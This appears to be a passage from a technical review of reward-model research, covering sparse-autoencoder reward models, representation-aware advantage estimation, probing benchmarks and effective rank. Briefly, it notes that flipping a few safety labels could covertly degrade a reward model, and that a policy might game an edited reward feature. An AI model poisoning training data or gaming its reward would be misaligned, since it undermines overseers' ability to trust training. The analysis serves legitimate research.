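Nath and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, in segments of up to 52 tokens. The reward model was the contrastive one from the Helpful-Harmless experiment. Their confidence score was the cosine similarity between the reward model's representation of the candidate and a prototype. The prototype was the average representation of 20 answers from the HelpSteer dataset that annotators had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity.

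For the baseline, they fine-tuned the language model on the same 20 answers and used its own confidence to guide the search. GPT-4 compared the two systems' answers to HelpSteer's roughly 1,800 test prompts. It judged each pair five times, and they took the majority verdict.

| Attribute | Prototype wins (%) | Baseline wins (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.8 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
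| Correctness | 56.1 | 43.9 | 12.2 |
| Coherence | 58.3 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Complexity | 60.8 | 39.2 | 21.6 |

Nath and colleagues report the last column as percentage improvements, such as a 9.6 percent improvement in helpfulness. These figures are gaps between win rates and don't measure how much the answers improved. Two equally good systems would each win 50 of every 100 comparisons. The prototype won about 55 on helpfulness, 56 on correctness, 58 on coherence and 61 on complexity.

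Because one prototype represented all four attributes, the results don't show that a developer can control the attributes separately. The results might also partly reflect answer length, because the prototype's answers are longer in most of the printed examples, and judging each pair five times doesn't remove a language-model judge's preference for long answers. The improvement in correctness is also somewhat doubtful, because in one example that Nath and colleagues count as correct, the steered model writes that the pound is a metric unit.

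The baseline differs from the steered system in its fine-tuning, in the model that scores the candidates and in the use of a prototype, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Keeping the search fixed and changing only the confidence score would be more informative. Using the contrastive model's ordinary reward score would test whether the prototype is needed, and making the prototype from an ordinary reward model's hidden states would test whether the contrastive loss is needed. Showing control over single attributes would require a separate prototype for each, and the complexity prototype would have to increase complexity more than the others do.

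### Editing the reward through sparse features

A prototype combines everything its examples have in common. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is instead meant to separate the hidden state into features that a person can recognize. Its encoder turns the hidden state into a much longer vector that is almost all zeros, and its decoder reconstructs the hidden state from that vector. Training minimizes the reconstruction error. If training goes well, each number in the long vector, called a feature, responds to one recognizable kind of text.

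Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put such an encoder inside a reward model, which they call SARM. (This team is different from those behind SMORM and GPM.) They built it in four stages:

1. Train an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, taken at the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the long vector has 65,536 features, and the encoder keeps the 192 largest and sets the rest to zero.
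2. Remove all the layers above the middle one and attach the encoder in their place.
3. Freeze the encoder, then train the remaining layers and a linear head with the ranking loss, using the 80,000 pairs of the Skywork dataset.
4. Run the finished model on other preference data and have GPT-4o describe the texts that activate each feature.

The score is Σ zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight in the head. Suppose a feature that responds to polite refusals has a weight of 0.2 and an activation of 3 for some response, so it adds 0.6 to the score. Multiplying the weight by five raises the feature's contribution to 3.0, while the score of any response that doesn't activate the feature stays the same. In an ordinary reward model, nearly every number in the hidden state is non-zero for every response, so changing one weight changes nearly every score.

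To test this kind of editing, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most strongly associated with the preferred responses in a set of safety pairs and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts clearly rose, while the scores of all other responses, taken together, barely changed. This second group combines the dispreferred responses to safety prompts with every response to other kinds of prompt, which could hide a harmful shift in those safety responses. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the edit changed accuracy on safety pairs.

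The feature descriptions are also less precise than someone adjusting the weights would want. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as "ethical considerations", but one of the sentences that activate it only invites the user to ask more questions. Increasing the feature's weight would also reward that stock sentence, which a policy could easily learn to add.

On average, the sparse features did not reduce accuracy. The table compares SARM with a released Skywork reward model and with two altered versions of SARM.

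| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench 2, overall (%) | RewardBench 2, safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 | 71.8 | 94.2 |
| SARM | 4.3 | 73.6 | 91.3 |
| SARM, SAE trained on all tokens | 4.3 | 71.5 | 92.9 |
| SARM, random layer instead of the SAE | 4.3 | 68.4 | 88.9 |

SARM scored higher than a model with almost twice as many parameters, although it was less accurate on safety, the subject of the editing experiment. Its score dropped with a random layer, which suggests that the pretrained features were useful. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the most obvious alternative, an ordinary linear head on the middle layer of the same network, so we can't tell whether the SAE improved accuracy overall or lowered it and then made up only part of the loss. In a 3-billion-parameter model, varying the number of active features from 48 to 240 changed overall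 accuracy by less than one point. A developer can therefore choose the number mainly to make the features easy to read.

They trained no policy, and their claim of superior alignment performance refers to SARM's accuracy on RewardBench 2. It is unknown whether a policy trained against an edited reward would become safer or would find a superficial way to activate the edited feature. To test whether editing requires an SAE, an experimenter could take an ordinary reward model and subtract the average hidden state of unsafe responses from that of safe ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to the head's weights would also raise the scores of safe responses. The SAE would be worth using if it raised those scores as much while changing other scores less, and if the resulting policies behaved better.

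Sparse features can also help filter the data a policy trains on. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from a frozen language model and published SAEs. They chose the 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and the 128 that were active more often in dispreferred ones. For each feature, they measured how far the hidden state pointed in its direction, then trained a small head on the resulting 256 numbers with about 1,000 preference pairs. They had a policy write pairs of answers, one good and one deliberately bad, and removed any pair in which the reward model scored the bad answer higher. They then trained the policy on the remaining pairs with DPO.

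Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of head on the complete hidden state, a control that most of this work lacks. With Gemma 2 9B, this dense reward model was equally accurate or slightly more accurate on all three datasets.

| Reward model used to filter the pairs | Policy, SafeRLHF (%) | Policy, red-teaming (%) | Policy, TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Dense hidden state | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
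| Sparse directions | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 78.9 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

The sparse version produced slightly better policies. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its features changing less between the training pairs and the policy's own answers, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The SafeRLHF test has about 1,000 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the researchers reported the best of five rounds. The tests also measure only which of several given answers the policy gives the highest probability, not the quality of the answers it writes.

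*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with SARM, used sparse features to edit a reward model's training data. The team trained an ordinary reward model on about 102,000 safety pairs, then trained an SAE on its hidden states. They took the features that differed most between preferred and dispreferred responses and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as fully relevant to safety. They used these features to score each training pair by how strongly it favoured safe behaviour. Flipping the labels of a small number of the highest-scoring pairs and retraining made the reward model much less accurate on safety, with almost no effect on chat. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs made it more accurate on safety.

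These results suggest that the hidden states of a reward model trained without a special objective can be used to identify the pairs from which it learns safety. They also mean that someone able to alter a few labels could damage safety in a way that a general chat test would miss. Shi and colleagues compared their method with choosing pairs at random and with choosing them by the gap between reward scores. The second comparison matters more, because a reward gap can be computed without an SAE.

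### Sharing credit between similar responses

In reinforcement learning, the hidden state can help decide which responses deserve credit. GRPO and similar algorithms give each response an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. In GRPO, the advantage is the response's score minus the average score of the group of responses sampled for the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Any error in a score therefore directly affects the policy's update.

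Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, try to reduce these errors by letting responses with similar hidden states share their rewards. Their method, GraphAE, has five steps:

1. Draw eight responses to a prompt, and keep the reward model's score rᵢ and final hidden state zᵢ for each.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair, Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ is the median distance between responses in the group. Identical hidden states have a similarity of 1.
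3. Choose new rewards x that minimize Σ (xᵢ − rᵢ)² + λ Σ Kᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², with each pair counted once in the second sum. The first sum keeps the new rewards close to the old ones, and the second pulls the rewards of similar responses together.
4. Solve this exactly with x = (I + λL)⁻¹ r. The matrix L has −Kᵢⱼ in its off-diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is the total similarity of one response to the others.
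5. Compute the advantages from x instead of r, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

For example, suppose responses A, B and C are near paraphrases with a pairwise similarity of 0.95, and D has a similarity of 0.25 to each of them. With λ = 1, the rewards change as follows.

| Response | Score | Advantage from score | New reward | Advantage from new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
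| B | 2.0 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.21 | 0.34 | −0.74 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.77 | 0.13 | −1.23 |

The reward model scored C far below its paraphrases. GraphAE treats most of that difference as an error, so D becomes the response that training discourages most.

If all four responses were equally similar, the method would shrink every reward towards the group average by the same factor. GRPO would then cancel the change by dividing by the smaller standard deviation, so only differences in similarity can affect the policy within GRPO.

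Li and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a released Skywork reward model. They added GraphAE to GRPO, RLOO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts whole responses instead of single tokens. Language models judged the policies' answers.

| Algorithm | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Qwen, gain on Arena-Hard (points) |
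|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.3 → 42.9 | 34.9 → 37.6 | 6.3 |
| GSPO | 35.8 → 40.6 | 36.5 → 37.9 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 35.9 → 39.5 | 34.2 → 36.1 | 4.4 |

GraphAE helped in every case, considerably more with Qwen than with Llama. Qwen also learned faster with GraphAE, matching ordinary GRPO's best Arena-Hard score after 30,000 training steps instead of 50,000. The extra calculation takes less than a millisecond for a group of eight. The gains were much smaller on MT-Bench, where the score for Qwen with GRPO rose only from 7.84 to 7.85.

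Li and colleagues ran a control that gives a rough idea of the noise. To check whether smoothing alone would help, they pulled every reward towards the group average by a fixed proportion. The formula they give for GRPO cancels this change almost completely, as it does when all similarities are equal, so these runs should have produced nearly the same policy as ordinary GRPO. For Qwen, the runs' length-controlled win rates ranged from 34.5 to 36.4 percent. Li and colleagues blame strong smoothing for the lower results, but variation between runs seems more likely. If so, differences of up to about two points may mean little. Two of the three Llama gains are that small, but none of the Qwen gains are.

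Other controls changed the source of the similarities. With similarities based on score differences, Qwen did about as well as with ordinary GRPO. Similarities from the policy's own hidden states gave a moderate improvement, and assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong responses made the policy worse than ordinary GRPO. This is good evidence that the reward model's hidden state contains useful information that the score leaves out.

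Li and colleagues also found that GraphAE helped mostly on prompts whose responses had widely varying scores under ordinary GRPO. The average reward rose by 10.4 on the most variable prompts and fell by 1.4 on the least variable. Some of this may be regression to the mean. A group can vary widely because it happens to contain a few very bad responses, and a new group for the same prompt would then probably score higher under any method. Comparing two ordinary GRPO runs in the same way would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

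### What the distances measure

To explain why some reward models suit GraphAE better than others, Li and colleagues measured how strongly the distance between two responses' hidden states correlates with the gap between their scores. The gains are for GRPO.

| Reward model | Correlation | Gain on Arena-Hard (points) | Gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, plain win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.873 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
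| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.861 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.712 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

Li and colleagues take the correlation as a sign of how strongly the hidden states encode preference. But a linear head makes some correlation likely whatever the hidden states encode, because the gap between two responses' scores can't exceed the distance between their hidden states times the length of the head's weight vector. Responses whose hidden states are close together must therefore have similar scores. Even a head with random weights would usually produce a positive correlation. Computing the correlation for random heads on the same hidden states would provide a baseline.

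A very high correlation would not be good either. If distance were exactly proportional to the score gap, the hidden states would give the same similarities as the scores, and using similarities from the scores brought no improvement. GraphAE must therefore benefit from the part of the distance that the score gap doesn't explain. The three reward models also differ in their base models and training data, so many other things could explain the smaller gains with Eurus.

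GraphAE can remove real differences between responses as well as errors in their rewards. In one example, the prompt asks for running totals of the numbers from 1 to 5. One response wrongly gives 15 in every row, and another gives the correct totals. Their hidden states are very close, with a similarity of 0.90, and the reward model scored the wrong table higher, at 1.40 against 1.32. GraphAE lowered the wrong table's reward to 1.36, halfway between the two scores. If the reward model had ranked the tables correctly, the same smoothing would have narrowed the correct table's lead. This could matter most in reasoning, where Xie and colleagues found that the hidden states in a pair tend to be closest. GraphAE was tested on general chat prompts, so its effect on mathematics or code, where one mistake can decide the outcome, is still unknown.

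Li and colleagues did not train any of the three reward models themselves, so their GraphAE results provide no evidence for any special training objective. Testing one would require reward models with the same base model and data but different losses, each used with and without GraphAE. If GraphAE produced a larger gain with one of them, that would mean its loss had arranged the hidden states in a way that gives policy training useful information beyond the score. Nath and colleagues' contrastive loss might do poorly in such a test, because similarities that closely track the score would give GraphAE little additional information.

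## Measuring the quality of a representation

If a training objective improves a reward model's hidden states, the improvement should be measurable in the hidden states themselves. Li and colleagues used the correlation between hidden-state distances and score gaps, but this is a poor measure because a linear head partly guarantees the correlation. Researchers more often use probes, which test whether the hidden state contains a particular kind of information, or geometric statistics, which describe how a set of hidden states is spread out and don't require labels.

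### Probing a frozen reward model

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a response from a network's hidden state, while the network itself stays frozen. A probe could have distinguished the earlier correctness and length models, which had identical training losses. On responses whose length is unrelated to their correctness, a probe for correctness would succeed with the correctness model but do no better than guessing with the length model.

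Huo and colleagues built a benchmark of such probes, MRMBench, which covers six dimensions of preference. Its harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades responses on four levels of harm. Its ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer and run from 0 to 4. The easy version merges the ratings into two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three, such as harmful, slightly harmful and harmless.

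The probe has one weight vector per class, w₁ to w_k. For a response with hidden state h, it predicts the class with the largest h · w. Each probe trains on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses, and its score is its accuracy on about 1,000 others. Huo and colleagues take h from the last layer, which gave better results than earlier layers in the two reward models they checked. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, probing one dimension took about 40 minutes on two GPUs.

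A high score on verbosity means the hidden state distinguishes long-winded responses from concise ones. It doesn't measure which kind the reward model rewards more, or whether the reward head uses the difference.

### What to compare a probe score with

A reward model inherits much of what its hidden states contain from its base model, so its probe scores mean little without the base model's scores for comparison. MRMBench includes such baselines, but Huo and colleagues describe them as trained on preference data in the main text and as not trained on it in the captions of the full results. The captions must be right, because the baselines are ordinary chat models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the discussion contrasts that model with a reward model trained from it.

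The table shows accuracy for these baselines and for reward models from the same model families. Skywork and FsfairX are released reward models that give a single score. The means over five dimensions are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Harmlessness, easy (%) | Mean of the other five, easy (%) | Mean of all six, easy (%) | Mean of all six, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, baseline | 80.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 62.0 |
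| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 66.5 |
| GPM, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9 | 77.4 | 79.6 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, baseline | 77.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 59.1 |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 83.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| GRM, Llama 3 8B | 82.0 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 64.3 |

All four reward models scored four to five points above their baselines on both versions, so preference training seems to make these properties easier to read from the hidden state. The choice of objective made no visible difference. The General Preference Model (GPM) scored 0.4 points above Skywork on the easy version, and GRM scored 0.3 points below FsfairX, but each mean over six dimensions has a standard error of at least half a point from the choice of test responses alone. The models in each pair may also differ in their training data, so these comparisons are weak evidence about whether GPM's vectors or GRM's text-generation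 loss left more information in the hidden state.

The scores also need to be compared with the score of a probe that always gives the same answer. Huo and colleagues don't report this baseline, but their results suggest what it would be. Two small reward models built on unrelated base models, Gemma 2B and OpenLLaMA 3B, have almost identical scores on all six dimensions of the easy version: 54.5, 71.7, 74.5, about 72.6, about 91 and 82.2 percent. The row for a third, UltraRM-13B, contains the same six numbers, with five of them in the wrong columns. The helpfulness score of 71.7 percent also appears in the hard version, where the "helpful" class is the same. The most likely explanation is that these probes always chose the most common class.

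If so, guessing the same class every time averages 74.4 percent on the easy version, better than the Llama 3 baseline. On the five dimensions other than harmlessness, it averages 78.4 percent, better than every model in the table. Among nearly 30 released models, only two clearly beat it on those five dimensions, by about one point. GPM's whole advantage over constant guessing comes from harmlessness.

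The hidden states may still contain information about the other dimensions. In the training data, 58 percent of responses are in the "helpful" class, compared with an apparent 72 percent in the test data, so a probe can learn something real and still lose accuracy by predicting the rarer class too often. AUROC, or accuracy averaged over the classes, would show whether the probe had learned anything.

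### How the probe itself can mislead

How a probe is trained can also affect its score. Huo and colleagues train theirs for one pass through the data, about 100 updates with batches of 128, at a learning rate of at most 0.00005. The probe's output is a product of its weights and the hidden state, so it changes more slowly during training when the hidden states have a smaller magnitude. Two reward models with the same information but hidden states of different magnitudes could therefore get different scores. Rescaling the hidden states to a common magnitude and training the probe until it stops improving would remove most of this problem. The random seed can also change the order of models with similar scores. When Huo and colleagues ranked eight of the best reward models with three different seeds, the rankings had an average correlation of about 0.9.

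Errors in the test data can do much more damage. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) withdraws the main results of its earlier version. The study used Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data to test how well probes of a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter language model could predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The earlier version reported 84.5 percent accuracy for a linear probe and 95.2 percent for a small neural network that read both replies. The corrected figures are 61.5 and 64.7 percent.

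Most of the network's apparent success came from the order of the replies. It trained on pairs in random order, but the test always put the preferred reply first, and the network strongly tended to choose the first reply. It scored 94.9 percent in a rerun of that test, but only 19.2 percent with the order reversed. The linear probe's score was too high because its test examples came from the same pairs as its training examples. A later correction introduced an error in the other direction by cutting off the ends of long conversations, where the replies differ, which made 7.7 percent of the test pairs identical.

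Kirin also compared the probes with simple baselines. Choosing the longer reply was right 51.8 percent of the time, and a classifier using only the replies' lengths and the sizes of their hidden states was right 52.9 percent of the time. The linear probe did clearly better, so length alone doesn't explain its accuracy. A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9 percent on the same pairs, so a linear probe can underestimate what the hidden state contains. But the linear probe is the more relevant test for a reward model with a linear head, because the head can use only information that a linear function can extract.

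### Probe scores and the resulting policies

Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe scores predict how good a policy will be. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. They then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model, starting each time from the same Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on 100,000 preferred responses and using the same prompts and settings.

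GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy, one dimension at a time. The prompts for harmlessness came from XSTest, a safety test, and those for the other dimensions came from AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and Huo and colleagues discarded inconsistent verdicts. On every dimension, the win rate correlated above 0.8 with the reward model's probe accuracy on the hard version. Human judgements of answers to 200 prompts gave similarly strong correlations for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

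Ten reward models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. For an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. Even this interval assumes the observations are independent, but the ten models come from only two base models, each trained on five amounts of data.

The design also can't isolate the effect of representation quality. A reward model trained on 400,000 pairs will probably have higher probe scores than one trained on 50,000, along with better reward-head weights and more accurate reward scores. Any quantity that improves with more data or a larger base model would correlate with the policy's win rate, whether or not it affected the policy.

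The results for complexity and verbosity suggest such a common cause. GPT-4 was instructed to choose the answer that was easier to understand when judging complexity, and the more concise answer when judging verbosity. So reward models whose hidden states distinguished verbose from concise responses more accurately produced policies that wrote more concise answers. But a reward model that preferred verbose answers would have just as high a probe score, so something besides the information in the hidden state must explain why the policies changed in that direction.

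Huo and colleagues compared MRMBench with accuracy on preference pairs from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench. The correlation with the policies' overall win rate was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. Averaging the MRMBench and RM-Bench scores raised the correlation to 0.92. With only ten reward models, the 95 percent intervals are about 0.59 to 0.97 for MRMBench and 0.30 to 0.95 for RM-Bench, so the experiment doesn't establish that probing predicts win rate better than accuracy on a good set of pairs. The reported p-value for RM-Bench is 0.046, but a correlation of 0.78 across ten reward models would give about 0.008. The paper also doesn't compare MRMBench with the simplest alternative, accuracy on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback itself.

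### Dropping unfamiliar responses during PPO

Another experiment by Huo and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the hidden state contains useful information, because they used it to choose which responses the policy trained on. For each of the six dimensions, they grouped the labelled responses by label and calculated the average hidden state, or centroid, of each group. During PPO, they measured the Euclidean distance from each new response to the nearest centroid. They left out of the update any response more than 140 away, because they considered the reward model's score for it less reliable.

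The resulting policy won 62.5 percent of comparisons with the starting policy. Ordinary PPO won 57.3 percent, and a control that dropped the same number of responses at random won 54.3 percent. The control's lower win rate shows that training on fewer responses didn't cause the improvement. These win rates come from a single training seed, and each has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, given the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0.

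The improvement didn't depend on a precise threshold. In a separate set of runs, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 57.4 percent, while five thresholds from 100 to 180 gave win rates between 59.6 and 63.5 percent. The lowest threshold, which dropped nearly half the responses, gave the smallest improvement.

Huo and colleagues interpret a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on the corresponding dimension, but their results count against this. The policy won 63.5 percent of comparisons with two groups per dimension and 63.0 percent with a single group. A single group merges all the labels, so its centroid contains no information about which responses were helpful or harmful. The filter seems to work by removing responses unlike the labelled data as a whole. It resembles Miao and colleagues' IBL penalty, but IBL needs an InfoRM reward model, while the filter worked with an ordinary one.

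### Effective rank

Geometric measures avoid the need for labels. The most common is effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of hidden states makes use of. To calculate it, stack the hidden states of many responses as the rows of a matrix and find the matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Each belongs to one of a set of perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the hidden states extend along it. Then divide each singular value by their sum to get pₖ, and calculate

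effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

For singular values of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and the effective rank is e^0.325 = 1.38. The effective rank would be 2 if the two values were equal and 1 if only one were non-zero. Here the hidden states span two dimensions, but their components along the second are so small that the effective rank is closer to 1.

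Some researchers calculate effective rank from the squares of the singular values, which would reduce it in the example from 1.38 to 1.07. Subtracting the average hidden state first also changes the result, and the effective rank can't exceed the number of responses or the length of the hidden state, whichever is smaller. Values from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

Effective rank also doesn't depend on what the directions mean. A hidden state that records only correctness has an effective rank of 1. Adding a second number could raise this to nearly 2, whether that number recorded factual detail, length or random noise. A linear head needs only one direction to rank responses perfectly, so a low effective rank isn't necessarily a fault in a reward model.

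### A doubling of rank in image-editing rewards

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, report the clearest case of a higher effective rank accompanying better rewards. (This team is different from those behind GRM and CausalRM.) Their reward model, JRM, scores edited images. Like GRM, it trains with a ranking loss and a text-generation loss on the same hidden state, but in JRM the text is a critique of the edit. GPT-5 wrote a critique for each of 200,000 training examples. The text loss has a weight of 0.7, compared with GRM's usual 0.01. After training, JRM computes its score without generating text.

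As controls, Yang and colleagues replaced the critiques with neutral captions, or shuffled them so that each edit was paired with the critique of another. They measured the reward models' accuracy on EditReward-Bench and MMRB2. They also used the reward models to train an image editor, OmniGen2, with a version of GRPO, and measured how much its scores rose on two editing benchmarks. Its starting scores were 6.42 on GEdit-Bench and 3.44 on ImageEdit-Bench.

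| Training signal | Effective rank | EditReward-Bench (%) | MMRB2 (%) | Policy gain, GEdit-Bench | Policy gain, ImageEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss only | 46.86 | 79.2 | 65.2 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| With captions | 78.67 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| With matching critiques (JRM) | 91.77 | 85.1 | 69.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| With shuffled critiques | not reported | 68.3 | 59.2 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

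Effective rank, accuracy and policy gains rise together over the first three rows. The comparison is unusually well matched because the reward models share an architecture, preference labels and images. Three further policy runs with JRM gave average gains of 0.95 on GEdit-Bench and 0.48 on ImageEdit-Bench, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04. JRM's advantage over the ranking loss is therefore clear on ImageEdit-Bench but less certain on GEdit-Bench. The repeated runs all used JRM, so they don't show how much the ranking-only result would vary.

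The effective rank of 78.67 for captions is doubtful because it doesn't match the spectral entropy (the sum inside the exponential) that Yang and colleagues also report. That entropy, 4.1023, would give an effective rank of about 60.5. The reported entropy and effective rank do agree for the ranking loss and JRM. Both 60.5 and 78.67 lie between the effective ranks of the other two models, so the order is unaffected. Isotropy, which measures how evenly the hidden states spread over directions, gave a different order, with captions slightly ahead of JRM (0.1223 and 0.1199).

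The last row is missing the effective rank for shuffled critiques, which could have tested the measure. Shuffled critiques made the reward model and the policy worse than the ranking loss alone, although they contained the same sentences as the matching ones. If they had also raised the effective rank, we would know that a higher rank can accompany worse rewards, while a lower rank would have strengthened the case for the measure. The experiment does show that relevant critiques help, but the rank may have risen as a side effect of learning to write them.

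### Why a higher rank is not always better

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) interpret effective rank in the opposite way, taking a high value as a sign of noise and a low one as a sign of a compact representation. They studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that refines its hidden states over 32 steps before writing an answer. On school mathematics problems and Python programming tasks, the hidden states that led to correct answers consistently had a lower effective rank than those that led to wrong ones.

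This result doesn't contradict JRM's, because Yang and colleagues measured how hidden states vary from one edited image to another, while Du and colleagues measured how they vary from token to token within one answer. A model's hidden states could vary in many ways between answers and still be closely aligned within each answer. The rank within an answer can also depend on its length, since a short answer can't have a high rank.

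*RankMe* (2022) found that, among image models trained with the same method, a higher effective rank usually meant better accuracy for a classifier trained on the representations. In one case, the highest rank didn't give the best accuracy, and the paper warns against using rank to compare different training methods. That warning applies directly to reward models, where the goal is usually to choose between training methods.

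Training settings can change the effective rank by themselves. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models with different batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. They mainly studied the matrix that converts hidden states into next-token predictions. Better models tended to have a higher effective rank in this matrix, but among models of the same size with nearly the same loss, the rank varied by a factor of two in one case and eight in another. Larger batches raised the rank without reliably improving performance, and weaker weight decay lowered it. The effective rank of the final hidden states varied little and didn't explain the differences in performance. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only between models with matched training settings, and using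 them alongside tests of performance. Wang and colleagues' contrastive reward models wouldn't qualify for such a comparison with their baselines, because they trained with half the batch size.

A higher rank can also help a new classifier without helping the model's own output. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Enlarging its text network substantially raised the effective rank of its image representations, and linear-probe accuracy rose in a similar pattern. But as the title indicates, a larger text network can make CLIP worse at zero-shot classification, which compares images with written descriptions and trains no new classifier. A reward model could have the same problem if its hidden state gained information that a probe could learn to use but its own head didn't use.

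The methods that improved policies in earlier experiments probably don't all change effective rank in the same way. JRM raised it, but InfoRM's penalty and Nath and colleagues' contrastive loss would tend to lower it, because the penalty discards information and the contrastive loss lines up good responses along a shared direction. A reward model may need more directions if it has lost useful features and fewer if a policy can exploit the ones it has, and effective rank alone can't distinguish these cases.

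### An order for the checks

Accuracy on unfamiliar data should be measured first, because it is the quickest way to find out whether a new objective has improved the rewards. Probes and a retrained head can then help show whether the change is in the hidden state or the head. Retraining the head means freezing the reward models trained with and without the new objective, then fitting a new linear head to each on the same varied set of preference pairs. If the new objective's advantage disappears, it was probably in the original head's weights. If it remains, the hidden state holds the information in a more usable form.

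Effective rank takes almost no time to compute, but it should come after these checks because its value is hard to interpret without them. Policy training comes last because it takes the most compute. Each check needs a baseline reward model trained from the same base model on the same data but with the ordinary loss, preferably with several training seeds for both models.

| Check | What else to compare | False conclusion to avoid |
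|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and AUROC on unfamiliar responses | Accuracy on familiar responses | The hidden state must have improved, when the head may simply have better weights |
| Linear probes on the frozen hidden state | The base model, a constant guess and a probe given only length | The reward uses whatever the probe can find |
| A new head on the frozen hidden state | A new head on the ordinary reward model | A hidden state that supports a better head will keep doing so as the policy's responses change |
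| Editing one decisive feature of a response | An edit of similar size that shouldn't affect quality | The reward responds correctly to features that nobody edited |
| Effective rank | The same responses, formula and training settings | A higher rank means more useful information, or a lower one means less noise |
| Training a policy | Several reward models for each objective | A better policy proves that the hidden state caused the improvement |

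## Whether a better reward model trains a better policy

Training a policy takes the most compute of any way to judge a reward model, so developers would like to predict the outcome from the reward model's accuracy. Earlier results are mixed. Nath and colleagues' more accurate reward model produced the better policy, but in CausalRM's mathematics experiments, reward models with almost equal accuracy produced very different policies. Several groups have directly tested how accuracy relates to policy quality by training policies against a range of reward models.

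### Early doubts

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn replaced human judges as the true reward, and the other nine served as imperfect proxies for it. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured how often the proxy and the true reward agreed on pairs from RewardBench. They then optimized a policy against the proxy and measured how much of the possible improvement in true reward it achieved. For example, if optimizing against the true reward raises the policy's average true reward from 1 to 3, and optimizing against the proxy raises it only to 2, the policy achieves half of the possible improvement.

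The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, and policies trained against equally accurate reward models could differ considerably. The design probably overstates how well accuracy predicts policy performance, because the ten reward models differed mainly in label noise, which tends to make a reward model worse at everything. Reward models with different base models or training objectives can be equally accurate but make quite different mistakes.

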